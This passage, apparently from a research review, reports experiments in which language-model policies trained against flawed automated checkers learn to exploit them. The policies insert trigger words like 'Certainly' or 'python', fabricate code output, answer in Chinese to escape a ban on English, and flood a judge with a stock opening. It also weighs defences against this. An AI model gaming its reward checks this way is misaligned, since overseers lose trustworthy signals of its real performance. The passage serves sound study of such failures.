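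The checker stayed the same, but its error rate changed because that rate is an average over the answers the current policy writes, and training changes those answers. The assumption behind the theory of random errors fails because whether the checker errs depends on the answer itself, not only on whether it is correct. The adversarial theorems don't apply either, because they need a fixed limit on the outlier fraction. On the harder prompt, the share of undeserved rewards rises from 0.8% to 80% without any attacker.

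Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the correct answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. The table shows the accuracies that Gupta and Joshi report, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

| Checker's error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random, at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
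| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct number | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

Even rejecting nearly all correct answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. Qwen got around the ban on English by answering in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

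The two trigger words had such different effects because the model changed its behaviour in different ways to include them. To include "Certainly", it put the word in front of its usual reasoning. To include "python", it wrote imitation code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this by checking whether answers with a given phrase were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually disappeared.

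The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained models would be. When the checker accepted numbers close to the correct one on only one side, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models were worse. Errors on one side pushed the policy towards guessing too high or too low.

Similar failures occur with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs then became "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers. But not every systematic error gets worse. Incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and false positives didn't increase over 800 steps.

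Corrections that use known error rates, like the corrected loss for preferences, also exist for checkers. They helped with random errors, but one failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though it used the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections against errors that the policy can exploit.

Occasionally using a perfect checker helps more with plateaus than with collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was enough to get past a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Another defence is to retrain the judge on phrases known to fool it. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search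 found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.
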